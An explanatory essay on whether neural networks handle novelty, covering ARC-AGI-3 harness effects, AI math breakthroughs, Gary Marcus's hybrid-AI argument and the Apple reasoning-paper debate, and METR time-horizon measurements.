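A score of 100% is well above what a typical person achieves, because about half the people who finish a level take more actions than the median and others never finish. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average tester would have scored 48%.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best score for a commercial model was 0.51%. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, reached 7.8%. The same generation of model scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, so the pattern of April 2025 seemed to be repeating. People coped with the new format, but a model that had nearly mastered the previous test could barely play. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash showed the same gap as late as October, scoring 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

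### The standard harness and the provider adapter

The 7.8% score puzzled OpenAI because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a famous open problem in graph theory, the cycle double cover conjecture. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders attribute much of the failure to the harness, the software that stores a model's notes, runs its code and feeds it the next input.

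ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again before each move. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises older material. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

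Chollet accepted this as fair because the settings were available to all of OpenAI's customers and nobody had developed them for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder quotes him as seeing "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but he thought that acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

Zeng and colleagues went much further with a harness called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against what has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games. That score is somewhat inflated, because the team reran any game that scored below 80, using a higher effort setting, and kept the better result, and because anyone can study the public games in advance. But the score rose from 13% to 95% without any change to the neural network, so the original score was a bad guide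 to what the network could contribute. The result doesn't settle whether a network that needs such a harness supports Marcus's position.

ARC Prize now publishes two kinds of score. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With a provider adapter, it can also use its developer's own memory features, which for OpenAI's models are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two scores on the semi-private games for that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026.

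| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. The run with the adapter that scored 99.9% also cost less, at about $19,000 in total, against $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

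Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the first score used an adapter and the second used the standard harness, and admits that its own launch coverage made the same comparison. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still enormous for two months. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% on the standard harness and 100% with the adapter. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2%, according to Faisal.

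The standard harness is better for ranking companies' models, because every model gets the same interface. It also tests whether a model writes down the right things, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage under those conditions. But the adapter gives a better comparison with people, who kept their train of thought between moves. The adapter score is also more relevant to the novelty claim, because taking away a model's memory is a poor way to test that claim.

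With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people even after it became able to win. A system that only matched situations to stored examples should have needed a lot of trial and error in a game it had never seen, so this result is some of the best evidence against the novelty claim.

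The games are still simple worlds, with fixed goals and actions that always have the same effect. Marcus could also point out that the best models failed both new ARC tests at first, while ordinary people could do them without special preparation. Faisal says ARC Prize plans ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. It will target the invention of new ideas, and its first results will show whether the same thing happens again.

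### From olympiad proofs to open problems

In spring 2025, the models also looked weak at mathematical proofs. They had scored high on AIME, but it asks only for a whole number, so a model can get full marks with a faulty argument. Soon after that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues gave reasoning models its six problems, which require full proofs (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025). Nearly all the models earned less than 5% of the points, and the best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about 25%.

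That July, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The problems were new and required proofs, like those in *Proof or Bluff?*, so the weakness that paper found had lasted only a few months in the most advanced models.

Scores on FrontierMath took a little longer to rise. In April 2025, Epoch measured the released o3 at about 10%. By September 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark, up from 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both Tier 4 figures come from OpenAI, whose access to FrontierMath solutions had complicated the 2024 result. Open problems avoid this difficulty because nobody has the solutions.

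In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946. Erdős conjectured that for any ε > 0, fewer than n^(1+ε) pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart once n is large enough. The model showed that for some fixed δ > 0, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more than n^(1+δ) such pairs. Nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof, according to The Decoder.

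By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that a polynomial map can be undone by another polynomial map if its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches volume near each point, is the same non-zero constant everywhere. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to verify but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

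A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced it with Claude. The proof comes with formalised arguments that a computer can check. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, have real part 1/2. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's verdict that the proof "seems to be solid, but we're not sure what it tells us." The novelty claim is uncertain partly because it is unclear how much of the work was Alpöge's.

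A model cannot have memorised the answer to an unsolved problem unless someone published a solution that everyone else overlooked, which is very unlikely for problems this famous. These results therefore rule out the simplest version of the novelty claim, that networks succeed only when their training data contains the answer or a close variant of it.

The new proofs don't rule out the possibility that networks recombine techniques from the literature. The training data presumably included most of the relevant mathematics, and the proofs may be closer to it than their fame suggests. But human mathematicians also build on known techniques, so anyone who dismisses the proofs for this reason needs to say what would count as novel.

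A better reason for caution is that mathematics suits AI unusually well. Its problems are stated exactly, and a model can make many attempts and discard the failures. When the Tesla in Marcus's example encountered a person holding a stop sign, it had no exact statement of the problem and only one attempt. The companies also announce their successes without saying how many other problems their models tried.

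## Marcus's argument that reasoning models are hybrid systems

In June 2025, two months after OpenAI released o3, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which Marcus took as support for an argument he had been making since 1998. The researchers studied how reasoning models perform when a problem gets longer but its rules stay the same. They distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because answers can leak into the training data. For instance, models had done worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants had done better. So they chose four puzzles that they could enlarge one piece at a time, and used a simulator to check every move.

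The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, and the player must move it to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move n discs, the player moves the n − 1 smaller discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then M(n) = 2M(n − 1) + 1, so M(n) = 2^n − 1. Five discs take 31 moves, seven take 127 and eight take 255.

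Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its reasoning mode, was nearly perfect with five discs. Marcus pointed out in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* that it solved the seven-disc puzzle less than 80% of the time and the eight-disc puzzle almost never. The other reasoning models followed the same pattern, but their accuracy collapsed at different sizes. Near that point they also began to write shorter chains of reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the researchers put the solution method in the prompt and the model only had to follow it.

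Marcus read this as the old failure of neural networks outside their training data. Hanoi is an odd example, because its solution is widely available online. Another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, is better evidence for his view. Pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Claude failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, yet it made about 100 correct moves in a row on a ten-disc Hanoi puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the larger River Crossing puzzles are rare online, so the models had probably seen few of them.

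### Three objections to the Apple study

The most popular reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), was a short comment written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. It argued that Apple had measured the limits of its own test. Each move takes about 10 tokens to list, so a model with 64,000 tokens reaches its limit at 12 or 13 discs. But eight discs need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before the limit. Lawsen's revised explanation was that models cut long answers short, as when one wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

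Lawsen also noted that a single wrong token spoils a long answer, so even a tiny error rate can make a model fail. This effect is too weak to explain the collapse. If a model gets each move right with the same probability and solves seven discs 80% of the time, it should solve eight discs, which take about twice as many moves, about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. Claude's accuracy on eight discs was close to zero. Either the model lost track of the puzzle or it stopped writing out the moves, and the accuracy figures alone can't show which.

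Lawsen's best point is that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles were impossible. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for more than five pairs, yet Apple marked models as failing when they didn't solve it. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed Lawsen's comment as a joke, citing its creator's own account of how it came about. The impossible puzzles are still an error in Apple's study, though they don't explain why models failed with three pairs.

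Marcus had already answered the argument about output limits in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, where he pointed out that the eight-disc solution fits easily. He accepted that many people also fail at eight discs, but replied that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without errors. That is a reasonable demand to make of a product, but a weaker argument about intelligence, since nobody concludes from people's mistakes at Hanoi that people can't reason. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, thought the Apple study was a more thorough version of the many trick questions that expose the models' failings.

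The most relevant objection here came from Lawsen, who asked several models, including o3, to write a short program that solves Hanoi with 15 discs. The full solution has 32,767 moves, too many to list, but the models nearly always produced a correct program in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Marcus replied that success with code was "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", because code is symbolic and the models could not reliably solve the puzzle without it. He added that a model could have retrieved the program from the web, so writing it did not prove understanding.

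Marcus was right about the division of labour on this puzzle. Apple gave the models the method and they still failed, so the problem was in carrying it out, which an ordinary computer does perfectly.

### o3, Grok 4 and the Python interpreter

Marcus extended the point to the whole industry in July 2025, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. For certain kinds of problem, o3 writes a Python program, an interpreter runs it, and o3 continues from the result. The combination is a hybrid because the network is neural and the interpreter is symbolic. Marcus quoted Chollet, who had called this obvious and said the same of AlphaGo. He also quoted Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who in 2018 had credited recent progress to data and not to "people putting programs inside". Marcus argued that companies were now doing that.

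His main evidence was a chart xAI showed when it launched its Grok 4 model. It plotted scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Scores rose with more training compute alone but seemed to level off, and they were much higher when the model could use tools such as Python. Marcus admitted that the units on the horizontal axis were unclear, so the levelling off is hard to interpret. The gain from tools is easier to accept and supports a modest version of the hybrid claim, that neural networks often do better with symbolic tools.

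This is much weaker evidence for the stronger claim, that progress *needs* such tools. As Marcus himself wrote, OpenAI had introduced its code interpreter in 2023, so the interpreter can't be what set o1 and o3 apart from earlier models. He suspected that even GPT-4 was not a pure neural network, because it probably had some symbolic filters to block unwanted output. If a filter is enough to make a system a hybrid, then nearly every commercial AI product is one, including those he had cited as proof that scaling was failing, and being a hybrid can't explain why some systems succeeded and others failed.

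Marcus's second argument does not depend on Python. Reasoning models try several solutions and combine the results, and he counted these as techniques borrowed from symbolic AI. Developers also use symbolic rules to generate training data, as DeepSeek has acknowledged doing. But training data shapes a network without becoming part of it. o3-preview's search, if it had one, was not a search through code. Chollet had guessed that it searched through steps in ordinary language, and McAleese's simpler account did not require a search. Chollet's remark that more computing power for GPT-4 would not have produced o3's score supports Marcus on scaling, but it is not evidence of executable rules.

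Marcus's essay listed AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that wrote proofs in a formal language, among the successes of hybrid AI. AlphaProof had helped DeepMind reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. About a week after the essay came out, a newer DeepMind model weakened this example by reaching gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad while working entirely in ordinary language.

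Marcus called symbols "likely to be necessary but not sufficient". He warned that even with an interpreter, a network still writes the code, so the code tends to go wrong on unfamiliar problems. His public tone was more triumphant. In September 2025, a month after OpenAI released GPT-5, he wrote in The New York Times that he had been right about scaling. In a 2026 essay he called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, the biggest advance since the language model. Claude Code surrounds a language model with ordinary software that opens files, runs commands and returns the results. It is a hybrid by his definition, and a more substantial one than GPT-4 with a filter, but its abilities also depend heavily on the model inside it.

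### Explicit programs on the ARC tests

The ARC tests allow a closer look, because researchers have tried many designs on the same tasks. *ARC Prize 2025* credits much of that year's progress to refinement loops, in which a system proposes a program, tests it on the demonstrations, and uses the errors to revise it. Berman's Python-writing system from 2024 worked this way. Running a program is an exact test of whether it fits the demonstrations, unlike a network's own judgement. But the loop doesn't have to use code. The 2025 contest winner adjusted the network itself by training it further on each task.

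Nicky Case and Nora Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network. AlexNot searches for short programs that reproduce the demonstrations, using an evolutionary process to build candidates and hand-written pattern-matchers to guide the search. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, using 30 seconds of processor time per task at $0.000035 each. The released o3 had scored 2.9% on the semi-private tasks at $2.52 each.

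Case and Danger then combined AlexNot with the neural system that won the 2025 contest. The combination scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, compared with the neural system's winning 24.03%. The scores may come from different sets of tasks, so the true gain could be smaller than 7.5 points. Still, the symbolic system solved some puzzles that the neural one missed, which is the complementarity Marcus has always described. Case and Danger don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI.

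Faisal attributes the much higher scores of 2026 to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation". This explanation partly supports both sides, since test-time adaptation usually means further training of a network.

Explicit programs produced their largest gain on ARC-AGI-3, where the Schema harness represented the game rules as code. In the summer of 2026, that result made the hybrid claim look very strong. But in September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the provider adapter and no sandbox for running code, so a better network had made the explicit programs unnecessary, at least for these games.

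### Astra's shorthand

Marcus nevertheless saw Astra's result as a victory. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product created and manipulated symbolic models of the world. He was responding to ARC Prize's analysis of the notes Astra kept while playing. In one game the model had to adjust several coloured mechanisms and recorded its plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and the plan lists changes to the mechanisms in order. Other notes matched each operation to the screen position of its control.

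The notes are recognisably symbolic. They have names for objects and operations that apply to them, much as the equation y = 3x + 2, an example from Marcus's July 2025 essay, applies to any x. But ARC Prize calls the notation a shorthand rather than a full programming language, and no interpreter ran it. The network itself wrote the notes, read them and worked out what followed from them.

That seems to support one of Marcus's claims better than another. He has argued since 2001 that intelligence requires variables, structured representations and operations on them, and Astra's notes fit that view well. But he has also argued that engineers should build this machinery in, because networks would not acquire it from data. In his July 2025 essay he wrote that companies were building in the ability to run code, "rather than learning it". Astra seems to have learned its shorthand in training,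 and nobody designed the notation for ARC-AGI-3, which is closer to what Hinton's side expected.

Code may still help. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a separate harness, called PRO-LONG, that could execute programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, one to predict the guards' patrols, and another to check those predictions against the screen. A model with an interpreter can choose between notes and software, but the claim that code is useful when available is much weaker than the claim that it is necessary for progress.

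In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave a general reason to doubt the hybrid programme. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, researchers repeatedly built human knowledge into their systems, gained in the short run, and then lost to general methods that could exploit more computing power. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He singled out learning and search as the two general methods.

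Sutton favoured search through possible moves or programs, which is a classic symbolic technique. He objected only to people supplying the content, so AlexNot, with its hand-written pattern-matchers, is the kind of system that should fall behind by his argument. The best general models do score about seven times as high on ARC-AGI-2. Schema is less open to his objection because the model writes the rules of each game itself. Much of what Marcus now praises is compatible with Sutton's lesson.

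### Lean and the Riemann hypothesis

Marcus has better evidence from mathematics. In October 2026, the day after OpenAI released many new results, he wrote that the system might be a real step toward general intelligence or just a clever use of Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had not disclosed how often the system failed, or whether Lean only checked finished proofs or also guided the search for them. Both are reasonable questions, and their answers would bear directly on the hybrid claim.

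He was more definite about the Riemann hypothesis. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the achievement "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided Claude for months. The work also relied on Lean and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people had built over many years. The proof is 250,000 pages long, which is more than a person could check in a reasonable time, so confidence in it rests largely on symbolic software. Mathlib is also a counterexample to a simple reading of Sutton, because the human knowledge that people had laboriously written down in it helped with the proof.

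Mathematicians could check the recent Erdős and Jacobian results themselves, without this support. Lean seems to be essential for some kinds of proof but only convenient for others.

Marcus compared the Riemann proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov, a feat of special-purpose brute force that led to little else. The comparison suits Lean and mathlib, which are of little use outside mathematics and software. It fits Claude poorly, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software, summarise documents and play unfamiliar games. The checking may not carry over to other fields, since a biologist or a lawyer has no equivalent of Lean to reject a wrong answer before anyone relies on it.

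### Longer tasks, and how often they fail

In these later posts, Marcus centres his case on the remaining claim, about reliability. He wrote that the robustness of Astra's new ability was "THE key question", and that no AI he knew of had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks in his bet with Brundage. After the Riemann proof, he repeated that AI was not trustworthy enough for many applications.

The best general measurements come from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. In November 2026, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* reported time horizons of up to 27 hours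 for public models on a new and harder set of tasks. It estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A time horizon of 27 hours also means that the model fails half of the tasks of that length. Few employers would keep a contractor who failed that often, and the model's failures may not be obvious. METR's tasks for this estimate have checkable answers, so they come from the kind of domain where Marcus expects AI to do best. They provide little evidence of how well a model would write an accurate obituary or handle an emergency on the road.

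But the same figures are evidence against any claim that unreliability is a fixed property of neural networks. When the horizon was an hour, the best model failed about half of one-hour tasks. Models generally do better on shorter tasks, so a model with a horizon of 27 hours should now fail far fewer of the one-hour ones. Skilled people fail too, and METR found that models usually matched or beat the people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Errors no more frequent or serious than a competent person's would count against Marcus, and in that kind of work the models already come close to that standard.
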